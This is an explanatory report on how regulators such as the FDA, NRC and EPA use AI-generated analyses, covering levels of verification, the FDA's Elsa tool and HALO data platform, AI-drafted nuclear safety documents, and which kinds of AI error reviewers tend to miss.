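# Regulators' reliance on AI-generated analyses and their capacity to verify claims independently

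## What does it take for a regulator to check a claim independently?

Regulators are public bodies that decide whether a product or firm is safe enough to operate. Medicines agencies approve drugs, nuclear regulators license reactors, aviation authorities certify aircraft, and banking supervisors judge whether a bank could survive its losses. In all these fields, much of the evidence comes from the firm seeking approval, known as the regulated party. The firm sends the agency a submission containing its data and argument, and agency staff examine it before deciding. Artificial intelligence (AI) now produces parts of these submissions, and agencies have begun to use it to read them.

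An AI-generated analysis can be wrong, like any other, so it matters whether anyone at the regulator could tell. Verifying a claim independently means judging it by a method that could have shown it to be false and that the claimant does not control. This takes people, data, tools, time and legal powers, which together make up an agency's verification capacity.

### What the regulator decides and what the firm knows

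Drug approval in the United States is a typical case. According to *How Drugs are Developed and Approved*, by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, the company must test its drug and submit the evidence. The FDA uses that evidence to decide whether the drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks, what the label should say, and whether the manufacturing methods keep the product pure and consistent, according to its *New Drug Application (NDA)*. The FDA's *Step 4* states that the company must submit reports on all studies, data and analyses, from animal experiments to the final human trials. The review team then has 6 to 10 months to review them. A physician and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites.

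By the time a regulator reviews a drug, the company has worked on it for years. It knows which analyses it tried and dropped and which trial sites had problems, but the regulator may not be told. The Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), a record of talks by FDA officials, describes six doctors who ran trials and had committed serious misconduct. One of them had worked on 91 applications for 47 companies. The companies left these doctors' data out of their analyses, but none reported the doctors to the FDA, and no regulation required them to.

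AI developers have a similar advantage over anyone who wants to assess their products. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers hold the data and logs and control access to the model, so they largely determine what gets tested, who tests it and what the public learns.

### Five levels of checking

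"Checking" covers very different amounts of work. Five levels are worth separating.

| Level | What the checker does | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for consistency | Compares the parts of the submission with one another | The submission |
| Tracing | Follows a statement back to the record behind it | Access to original records |
| Recomputing | Repeats the reported calculation on the supplied data | The data and a full account of the method |
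| Rerunning | Answers the same question with the agency's own model | Tools of its own and people who can use them |
| Measuring afresh | Collects new data | Trials, laboratories or instruments, and time |

Suppose a company claims that its drug cuts deaths by 20%. In its trial, 400 of the 5,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 500 of the 5,000 who took a placebo.

A reviewer who reads for consistency looks for places where parts of the submission contradict each other. If a safety table lists 420 deaths in the drug group, the reduction is 16%, and the company has to explain the discrepancy. FDA reviewers do a good deal of this, comparing tables, summaries, patient listings and proposed labels, and one trial centre with another. Jay Siegel, then an FDA office director, said in the Institute of Medicine record that clinical and statistical reviewers often spent half or more of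 their time on the validity of the data in the broad sense. But reading for consistency cannot expose an error that appears everywhere in the same form, as when one AI model writes both the table and the summary from the same wrong figure.

In tracing, a reviewer follows the figure of 400 back to the list of patients, and the list back to the hospital's own records. This can expose a miscopied number, a study cited for something it does not contain, or a patient who never existed. To find deaths that the company left out, an inspector has to work in the opposite direction, starting from the hospital's records and looking for each death in the company's data. In the late 1990s, an FDA visit to one US trial doctor took 70 hours on average and cost $7,350, and many applications involved scores of sites. For 37 new drugs approved in 1997, inspectors visited between 2 and 13 US sites per drug.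 They sensibly picked the sites with the most influence on the result, but findings from those sites cannot be generalised to the rest.

Recomputing a result exposes errors made in getting from the data to that result. Suppose the company's program misreads a date format and counts 50 dead patients in the drug group as alive, so it reports 400 deaths. The true total is 450, and the true reduction is 10%. A statistician who writes a new program from the described method will find the error, but one who runs the company's program will get 400 again and will have to notice the error in the code.

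Rerunning the question reveals choices that affect the result but aren't mistakes. Perhaps the trial lost touch with 200 patients on the drug and 50 on the placebo, and the company counted them all as survivors. If a reviewer assumes instead that a fifth of them died, the death totals become 440 and 510, and the reduction in deaths falls to 14%. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived handbook on drug review, describes reviewers who dispute the company's choice of which patients to count and retest the drug's effect on a group they define themselves.

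Nuclear regulators call their version of this a confirmatory analysis. *Independent Confirmatory Calculations*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the computer codes the agency maintains for it. One of them, TRACE, simulates how a reactor behaves when it loses coolant, and staff use such results to check that the metal around the fuel stays below the legal limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. However, the NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016) allows staff to take design parameters from the application and enter them into an agency code, so if a parameter is false, the agency's result will be wrong.

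Only a new measurement is fully independent of the company's data. A new trial with new patients can expose invented data that everyone reviewing the original trial missed, or an effect that held only for the unusual patients the company enrolled. But a new trial can also mislead, because results vary by chance. With 400 and 500 deaths, chance alone leaves a 95% margin of roughly 9% to 29% around the claimed 20%, so a second honest trial might well find 12%. An ordinary FDA review does not include a new trial, since the company runs the trials.

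The fullest recent figures on how often findings survive these checks come from social and behavioural science, so they are only an analogy here. In these figures, reproducing a result means using the same data and code, and replicating it means collecting new data, a distinction that the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) helped to standardise. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports on SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested published claims.

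- Recomputing gave precisely the published result for 54% of 143 papers, and at least roughly the same result for 74%. Where the original researchers had shared both data and code, the precise figure was 77%. Where the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, it was 11%.
- Other analysts then reworked the same data in their own way, at least five of them for each of 100 papers. Only 34% of their analyses gave nearly the same number, although 74% led to the same conclusion.
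- With new data, 49% of 164 papers held up, and the typical effect was less than half its original size.

Recomputing should succeed more often with a drug company's file, because the regulator can demand the data. SCORE's finding that its measures were only weakly related to one another is more likely to apply to regulators. A claim that passes one kind of check may still fail another, so an agency that recomputes every result still needs to make the hospital visits.

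No agency applies every level of checking to every claim. The NRC job aid tells staff to run confirmatory analyses on a sample of cases, and to weigh the novelty of the design, the safety margin and the importance of the component. A branch chief should approve each analysis and the reason staff could not rely on the application. Staff may not base a finding only on their own calculation. If it differs significantly from the applicant's, they must ask the applicant to explain the difference on the record.

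### Four kinds of independence

The level of a check is how deep it goes. Its independence depends on which of four things the checker shares with the claimant: data, methods or tools, people, and interests.

In the early 1990s, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the Space Shuttle's flight software. Its report, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, called for checkers who had not helped to build the software and who had their own analysis tools. If they had to share a tool with the developers, they were to test the tool as well, in case it caused both groups to miss the same error. An agency runs the same risk when it reviews a submission with the AI model that drafted it. The committee was also sceptical of "embedded" teams, who work beside the developers, use their checklists and report to the same managers, because such a team can accept a faulty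 group decision without noticing.

A checker's interests depend partly on who directs and pays for the work. The committee wanted checkers to choose for themselves what to examine and how, with a budget outside the developer's control. NASA's own arrangements fell short of that. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but got part of its money from the programme. But the Air Force told the committee that the further checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

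The committee's list did not include data, which may be the most important of the four for a regulator, since reading, recomputing and rerunning all normally start from what the applicant supplied. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) gives an example. Ahuja was testing AI tools on financial paperwork and scoring them against an answer key. One entry in the key wrongly classed a client as meeting size thresholds that the client's figures fell below. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja had computed every statistic twice, with two programs that shared no code, and every check passed. The error came to light only because a result looked implausible.

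*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) explains that several indicators may agree because they share a bias, and that if two explanations predict exactly the same observations, more observations of that kind will never distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence or a defensible assumption.

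### Reliance and dependence

A regulator need not redo everything. Medicines agencies openly use each other's work, and their international coalition, ICMRA, encourages it. ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* adopts the World Health Organization's definition of reliance, in which an authority gives significant weight to another trusted body's assessment in reaching its own decision and remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for that decision. The statement adds that reliance should not replace continuing to develop expertise inside each agency.

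That last condition separates reliance from dependence, in which the agency could no longer replace or test the analysis by its own means. An agency might accept the company's 20% without recomputing it because the trial was simple and the margin wide. It is relying on the analysis if its statisticians could redo the work next week, but it is dependent if the last of them has retired, even though the file contains the same documents and the decision may be correct. Asking the agency to redo one analysis from scratch is a better test for dependence than checking the accuracy of its past decisions, which will not reveal the change.

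### Three routes for AI-generated analysis

AI-generated analysis reaches a regulator inside the submission, from the agency's own tools, or from a third-party assessor.

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI used for submissions, such as models that predict how the body handles a drug or that sort reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. It asks companies to show that a model is credible for its particular job, with more evidence where the risk is higher. It does not cover AI that only helps to write the submission, provided that this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It is unclear whether this exclusion applies to a drafting model that turns 16% into 20%, because the study's results have not changed but the reviewer reads a false figure.

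An agency that runs its own AI tools has more control, because it chooses when to use them and on what. But a tool that summarises a submission still uses only the applicant's data, and it may come from a supplier whose training methods the agency cannot inspect.

Third-party assessors work between the firm and the regulator, and they too can use AI for part of their work. In AI governance, the favoured design is the independent verification organisation, a licensed expert body that judges whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues point out that third-party assessors currently usually get access because a developer invites or pays them, so the developer controls the terms. Such an assessor may have its own staff and tools and still have interests tied to the developer's.

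### Language models, retrieval and the human in the loop

Much of the new analysis comes from large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and generate it by predicting likely continuations. They sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present a false or unsupported statement as fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the common failure as plausible language without enough grounding in the input, the retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge.

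Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns patterns from a huge body of text, and it will make errors even if every sentence in that text is true. The proof compares generating text with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Apart from correction terms that are often small, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate at sorting. The worst case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A count of deaths in an unpublished trial has about as little pattern as a birthday. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give points only for right answers, so guessing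 scores better.

Retrieval reduces the problem. Software first finds relevant passages in the source documents, and the model then answers from those passages and cites them. The model has less to recall, and a reviewer can start tracing a claim from its citation. Retrieval does not eliminate the problem, and Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis extends to models that search and retrieve. When Ahuja ran AI tools on real financial filings, 92 to 93% of the cited passages appeared in the filing. The test checked only whether the passage existed, and a genuine passage can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

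Ahuja also estimated how much of a tool's output people must still check if no more than 1% of it may be wrong. They would have to check all of it if the tool gave neither citations nor a stated confidence, and about half if it gave both, though even then the error limit held in only 17 of 20 configurations. On summaries of long documents, which are close to what a regulator wants from such a tool, the stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

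The usual safeguard is to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the model's output before it takes effect and answers for the decision, but the phrase does not specify how thorough the review must be. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, calls this safeguard unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. An agency could truthfully apply the term to a reviewer who has an hour to check a two-page summary for consistency, or to one who has a week, the patient data and a statistician, and can recompute the death rate.

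## Where do regulators already use AI-generated analyses?

Most of the public record concerns the FDA, which gave a language model to its whole staff in June 2025. The NRC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have been more cautious, and some European agencies have their own tools. The American agencies all present AI as an aid to human experts. They have said little publicly about how those experts check its output, and less about how often it is wrong.

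### Elsa's first months at the FDA

The FDA announced its first AI-assisted scientific review on 8 May 2025. Jinzhong Liu, an official in the agency's drug centre, said the tool let him finish review tasks in minutes that used to take three days, according to Law360. Commissioner Marty Makary promised that every part of the agency would have AI by the end of June. The FDA launched its tool, Elsa, on 2 June, four weeks early.

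In its launch announcement, the FDA described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising. Staff could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code for databases. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial plans and to choose priority targets for inspection.

BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* reports that FDA employees told other news outlets that the launch was rushed, that Elsa struggled with simple tasks, and that some of its answers were wrong or only partly right. But in a video, Makary cited a reviewer whose two or three days of work now took six minutes. Both accounts can be true, because a language model may do one task well and another badly.

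Later that month Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to cite sources. RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, includes his later clarification that this applied only when staff used Elsa on a document library with forced citations, and that otherwise it could hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim is too strong, given the limits of citations described earlier. Walsh also said that the agency used training and pop-up messages to tell staff to verify Elsa's answers, and that several people reviewed any work before it left the agency. About 6,000 employees were using Elsa each week.

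In July 2025 CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees about Elsa, the agency's generative AI. Three had found it helpful for jobs such as meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo, and three said it made up studies. CNN (2025) also reported that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers needed. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) quotes one employee's complaint that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable".

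A reviewer gave a similar account in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, saying they had stopped using Elsa to draft messages to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. One was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. Reviewers can catch an invented document by searching for it, but they have to read a real study to notice if Elsa has distorted its findings.

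Makary told CNN that he had not heard these concerns and that staff were free not to use Elsa. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and had led its story with "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. But the department told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training for that reason.

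The two sides agreed that Elsa could invent things but disagreed about how much it mattered. A handful of interviews can't settle the disagreement, because they show that false references reached reviewers but not how often. None of these reports identifies a drug decision that rested on a false reference. Elsa was also not central to drug review at the time. It had no access to agency files, and Makary said most staff used it for organising work, such as finding studies and summarising meetings.

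### Elsa 4.0 and HALO

In December 2025, the FDA gave staff "agentic" AI, which can plan and carry out a task in several steps. Mendez (2025), in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*, lists premarket reviews, the validation of reviews, and inspections among its uses. Mendez also cites the agency's figure that more than 70% of staff used Elsa. The FDA said the new tools were optional and included human oversight.

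On 16 April 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress that "over 90% of reviewers at FDA" were using AI, the Washington Examiner reported. The figure does not distinguish reviewers who use AI to tidy up meeting notes from those who ask Elsa to assess a trial. Kennedy also said that day that the FDA had approved two new cancer drugs in a record 45 and 55 days. *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026), from FactCheck.org, found the comparison with earlier approvals misleading. One decision expanded the use of an existing drug, the other approved a new combination, and both went through a new expedited programme, so the approval times are not evidence that AI speeds up approval.

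The FDA made the larger change on 6 May 2026, when it announced Elsa 4.0 and a data platform named HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data, and the agency began connecting Elsa to it. Before that, staff uploaded documents to each chat. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said. Elsa 4.0 can also analyse figures, draw charts, generate documents and run custom agents. By then the FDA had switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini.

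*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who may need earlier submissions, clearances of similar devices, trial evidence and reports of harm. Reviewers used to search several systems for these records, but with HALO they can search them all with one query.

This is convenient, but it makes the output harder to check. A reviewer who uploads five documents knows what material the model had. When software searches 40 data sources, the reviewer sees only what it found, and nothing in the summary shows if it missed a relevant study. Athni also warns that a retrieval error can now spread through the review process instead of staying within one query.

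The FDA tries to make Elsa's output traceable. Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a May 2026 conference, reports that Elsa retrieves passages from particular datasets and leaves an audit trail. It does this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to data sources. The trail helps trace output to its sources, but it would not by itself reveal relevant records that the search missed.

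The FDA also says that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would require the experts to read everything the model read, which would use up much of the time saved. The FDA does not explain in the announcement what verification involves in practice.

The FDA also uses AI to help assess the toxicity of substances from published literature. Steven Musser, a senior official in the agency's food programme, said at the same conference that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without considering the quality of the studies. Turow adds that the output can vary from one query to the next. Somebody therefore still has to read the papers and weigh their findings.

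At the conference, FDA officials also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug promotion, although they had said publicly that the agency did not use it for enforcement or external communications. The agency also uses AI to pick low-risk sites for one-day inspections. Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months* reports that inspectors had completed more than 40 of these, and that most ended with no action needed. The AI may have chosen the sites well, but inspectors also have less chance of finding a problem in a short visit. Full inspections of a few of the same sites, picked at random, would help distinguish between these explanations.

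According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, FDA officials describe their approach as "human in the lead" and say that AI makes no regulatory decisions for now, but they would not rule out its doing so in the future.

By late July 2026 Makary, Walsh and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, had all left. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who had worked on AI policy, told BioPharma Dive that it was unclear who now led or governed the agency-wide effort. The number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. The agency later appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, so readers may need that term to find its current policy.

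### Reactor licences and air quality

The NRC's use of AI is narrower. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agency's latest AI inventory has only four entries, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant and an in-house tool, SimplifAI. The NRC says staff use Copilot to help with licensing reviews, for instance to find precedents and compare documents, and that it is trying out a generative tool on an application for a new enrichment facility. As described, these tools handle documents and do not perform the analyses that the NRC runs with TRACE and its other confirmatory codes.

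In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews. The saving is months, according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. Reviews may well be months shorter, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to AI, because other measures could also shorten them. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) describes a push to approve new reactors within 18 months and a proposal to narrow environmental reviews. The NRC has also begun drafting its safety evaluations earlier and has cut its estimates of review time by at least 15%.

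*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) gives larger estimates, with possible savings of 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labour. These appear to be projections for a system that industry and government have not yet adopted.

Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said in September that she did not want to measure success by the number of tools. She would rather hear that a reviewer had found relevant information faster, or that a new employee could draw on decades of the agency's knowledge, without any loss of quality or independence in its decisions. Those gains are fairly easy to measure, but a loss of independence would be much harder to notice.

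The EPA publishes a longer list. Its inventory for 2025 has 82 items, including pilots and projects it has since retired. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that adoption is "much more aspirational than real", since many of the tools in use do routine jobs such as scheduling. These are some of the entries closest to regulatory work:

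| Task | Stage |
|---|---|
| Choosing which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect | In use |
| Ranking scientific literature for reviews of air quality standards | In use |
| Summarising public comments and drafting replies, in one region | Pilot |
| Extracting data from pesticide registration documents | Not yet in use |
| Looking for breaches of lead paint rules in documents, photos and leases | Not yet in use |

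The EPA classes only the first of the two tools in use as high-impact, but the second also deserves attention. It ranks scientific studies relevant to air quality standards, which limit how much of a pollutant outdoor air may contain. The literature is large, so human reviewers may never reach the bottom of the list. If the tool wrongly places an important study there, reviewers won't discover the mistake by reading the top hundred papers carefully. To check for such mistakes, staff would also have to read a random sample of the low-ranked papers.

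The inspection tool has a similar weakness. The EPA trained it on past compliance records, which contain the most information about the sites inspectors chose to visit. Violations they rarely looked for will hardly appear in the data. The agency could test for this by sending inspectors to some sites at random.

The EPA mostly relies on limiting the role of AI tools to guard against their errors. It says the comment summaries are not the "principal basis" for decisions. It intends to use AI to draft enforcement actions in the lead paint programme, but says deciding whether a firm has complied is the government's job.

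### European agencies

Turow mentions an AI initiative named Regulus at the European Medicines Agency. In 2024, the agency and the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies issued principles for staff who use language models, advising them to be careful about what data they enter and to cross-check the answers.

Bank supervisors have used AI to read documents for some years. By 2024 the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had a tool, Athena, for searching and comparing supervisory documents. Another, Heimdall, reads the questionnaires that banks submit about candidates for senior posts. Both help supervisors get through the documents they receive, as Elsa does for drug reviewers.

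### Why agencies want it

One argument for adopting AI is the amount of reading that reviews require. Drug and device applications often exceed 500,000 pages, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Meet Elsa* (2025). At a page a minute, one person would need about four working years to read that many pages. FDA officials say that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews from guidance, past decisions and submissions.

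*From Queue to Quality*, a paper from the US think tank R Street Institute, argues that delays in reviewing tobacco products also do harm. The FDA took nearly five years to decide on ZYN nicotine pouches and nearly four to authorise the Vuse Alto e-cigarette. Cigarette smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year, and with faster decisions some smokers might have switched to a less harmful product sooner. The paper accepts that nobody can calculate the harm precisely.

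R Street would give AI the repetitive work, such as checking that a file is complete, searching for evidence, comparing tables, spotting contradictions and checking calculations. Human reviewers would concentrate on whether the studies are trustworthy and whether the product would help or harm public health. This division is sensible and resembles the lower levels of checking in the first section. The paper's best evidence that faster review is possible is that the FDA's tobacco centre cut its backlog by about 70% in 2025, but that reduction has no clear link to AI. R Street presents AI as a way to build on that progress.

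Supporters also expect AI to make reviews more consistent. The EPA wants its pesticide tool to make data comparable from one submission to the next, which is difficult when different people extract the data by hand. Such a tool has to produce the same result each time it processes the same submission, and the FDA's experience suggests that agencies should test for this.

Musser said that AI is good at detecting odd patterns in imports and in food that sellers have adulterated for profit, and at "drawing conclusions that we as humans cannot see" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). The FDA has a pilot of this kind for shrimp. If people can't see the pattern, they need another way to confirm it. This is easy enough for shrimp, because a laboratory can analyse the shipment, but a suspicious pattern in reports of a drug's side effects might take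 a new study to confirm.

Robert Califf, who led the FDA under two earlier presidents, told NOTUS that AI could free reviewers from tedious work and give them more time to look for fabrication in companies' data. Whether this would improve the agency's ability to verify claims depends on whether managers use the time saved to recompute results and visit trial sites, or to shorten reviews and cut staff. The FDA dismissed about 3,500 people in April 2025 and later rehired some of them.

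### Measured results and officials' statements

Much of the evidence that AI helps these agencies consists of remarks by officials. Makary's six minutes and Liu's three days are single anecdotes, and Sall's claim about licensing comes without a published comparison. Figures on the share of staff who use a tool show that it is popular, or that managers encourage it, but not that its answers are right.

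The FDA receives about 12,000 freedom of information requests a year. Officials say that AI has made handling them 85% more efficient and that it blacks out confidential material with 98% accuracy, but they did not explain how they measured either figure. If the 98% refers to individual passages, the tool gets 20 in every 1,000 wrong, and exposing a trade secret is a more serious error than hiding a harmless sentence. Releasing documents is also a different task from judging whether a drug is safe.

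*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test that researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington built with FDA staff, comes closest to measuring review work. It concerns generic drugs, which the agency compares with the original product, partly by reading the original's label. The researchers used a language model to write more than 17,000 questions about 700 labels, with advice from FDA assessors on what makes a question relevant. They then tested ten general-purpose models, but not Elsa.

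When given the whole label, the models correctly answered on average 53% of simple factual questions and 40% of questions that needed facts from two sections. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, the averages rose to about 79% and 74%. The models evidently had trouble finding the right passage in a long document. A standard keyword search did not solve this, because for factual questions it ranked the right passage first only 56% of the time and left it out of the top ten about one time in five.

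These scores should not be read as Elsa's error rate. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Some of the shortfall may also come from the test itself. With the full label, a small model, Llama-8B, answered 50% of the factual questions correctly and the best model only 56%, a surprisingly small difference for models of such different ability. A question written from one section may have another reasonable answer elsewhere in the label, and a language model marked the answers. Still, the models did worse when they had to find the right passage than when they were given it. This is relevant to HALO, which depends on finding the right records among far more text than one label.

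Turow describes an automated FDA system, REN Bench, that tests the agency's tools by checking the output of language models against the agency's own datasets. The FDA does not appear to have published the results. In mid-2025 BioSpace could not establish how the agency evaluated Elsa's accuracy, and a year later Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive that the FDA was still not open enough about how it used AI.

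None of the three American agencies appears to have published how often AI output is wrong in real reviews, what share of those errors staff catch, or how much time AI saves after accounting for checking. An agency could estimate all three by having specialists redo a random sample of AI-assisted reviews without the AI's output. This would be expensive and would require people who can still do the work unaided.

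## What errors do AI-generated analyses contain, and which do reviewers miss?

The American agencies have not published how often the AI output in their reviews is wrong, so the best evidence comes from tests of what AI writes. In two tests reported in 2026, AI tools drafted safety documents for nuclear reactors and experts read the drafts. Both tests were small, and the organisations that ran them hope to use the technology. But the reports describe the errors in enough detail to show which ones a reviewer is likely to catch.

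### One chapter at Idaho National Laboratory

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, has built a facility for testing experimental reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat. The Department of Energy must approve a safety analysis for such a facility. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes using a Microsoft tool to draft the opening chapter of such an analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool retrieved passages from the design documents and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 and the only model the laboratory could use for this in its government cloud.

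The design documents allow the sealed containment building to leak at most 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at the test pressure. The AI draft gave the limit as 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of the sources. An inspector who relied on the draft could pass a building that leaked at nearly twice the permitted rate.

The team also gave two newer models the prompt for one section of the chapter, on the plant's major structures. Both got the leak limit right. The team scored the three versions of that section from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

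| Quality | Microsoft's tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

ChatGPT's text never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, but it still got full marks for factual correctness because that score covers only what the text contains.

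Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. They found descriptions of boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. The draft also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, thirty times what the facility can host. One analyst suspected that the model had generalised from larger gas-cooled reactors. Important design figures were missing, and some sections only described what they should contain. In places, the text included conversation between the AI agents that wrote the chapter.

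The model did not cause all of these problems. The reactor was hypothetical, so some of the missing figures did not exist yet, and the software that indexed the sources could not read tables or images. The people who wrote the prompts were not nuclear safety specialists.

The analysts still considered the chapter a useful start and estimated that it would save about 50% of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. The report later calls this saving "demonstrated" but gives no timings to support it.

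The laboratory had proposed a harder test in an earlier document of the same title (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts would compare the AI version with the human-written analysis that the Department of Energy had already approved, and department staff would carry out a mock review. The published study reports neither. Its chapter followed a newer template, so the team had no approved text to compare it with section by section. The study also covers only one chapter and does not count the errors, so it doesn't show how common they are.

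### 208 pages in a day

The Department of Energy (2026) announced a second test in March. Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, converted a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor into part of a licence application to the NRC. It produced 208 pages in one day, a job that typically takes a team four to six weeks.

According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert who reviewed the result said it was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that others will revise. A department spokesperson also said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges.

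Mistaking a safety limit for a normal operating value is a serious kind of error. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750°C and must never exceed 900°C. If a draft gives 900°C as the top of the operating range, the figure comes from a real document, but operators who follow the draft could run the reactor with no safety margin. The department's announcement does not mention this problem and describes Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

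The spokesperson attributed gaps in the draft to gaps in the preliminary analysis it was based on. This is plausible, and Gordian did flag missing information, which helps a reviewer. But neither account gives the number of errors the expert found or the number of gaps Gordian failed to flag.

### Which check exposes which error

The errors in these tests and the invented studies that FDA staff reported in Elsa's output fall into five types, each of which needs a different check.

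| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A study that does not exist | Tracing the citation |
| Wrong value | A leak limit of 10,500 in place of 5,500 | Tracing a copied value, or recomputing a calculated one |
| Content from another design | Boric acid control in a gas-cooled reactor | Comparing the draft with the actual design |
| Omission | No mention of the reactor protection system | Working from the design records to the draft, or redoing the analysis |
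| Wrong framing | A safety limit presented as part of the operating range | Reading the source in context, or answering the question afresh |

Invented sources are the easiest errors to catch, because a search for the document finds nothing. Wrong values take more work, because a reviewer has to find each figure in its source, and a 208-page document may contain thousands of figures.

A reviewer who knows the field but not the particular plant can miss content that comes from another design. For example, 600 megawatts is a believable power for a gas-cooled reactor, so only someone who remembers that this facility's maximum is 20 megawatts would see that the figure is absurd.

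A reviewer can check every citation and still miss omissions and wrong framing. A missing system has no citation to check, and the citation for the 900°C figure would be correct. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is "to redo the work the tool was meant to perform". This slightly overstates the problem, because a reviewer can list what any reactor application should contain, such as a shutdown system and a means of removing heat, and look for each item. But that list won't include a hazard specific to one site, which the reviewer would learn about only from the design records or a fresh analysis.

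The Idaho team also found signs that reducing one kind of error can increase another. The Microsoft tool has a setting for how closely a passage must match the request before the tool passes it to the model. With a loose setting, the draft included many features that are common at nuclear plants but that the sources did not clearly support. With the strictest setting, it omitted real details, such as the wind and snow loads the structures must bear. The team judged this by eye on a single section, so the evidence is only suggestive, but an applicant who uses a stricter setting to prevent invented details should probably check for omissions too.

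### How often AI drafts leave things out

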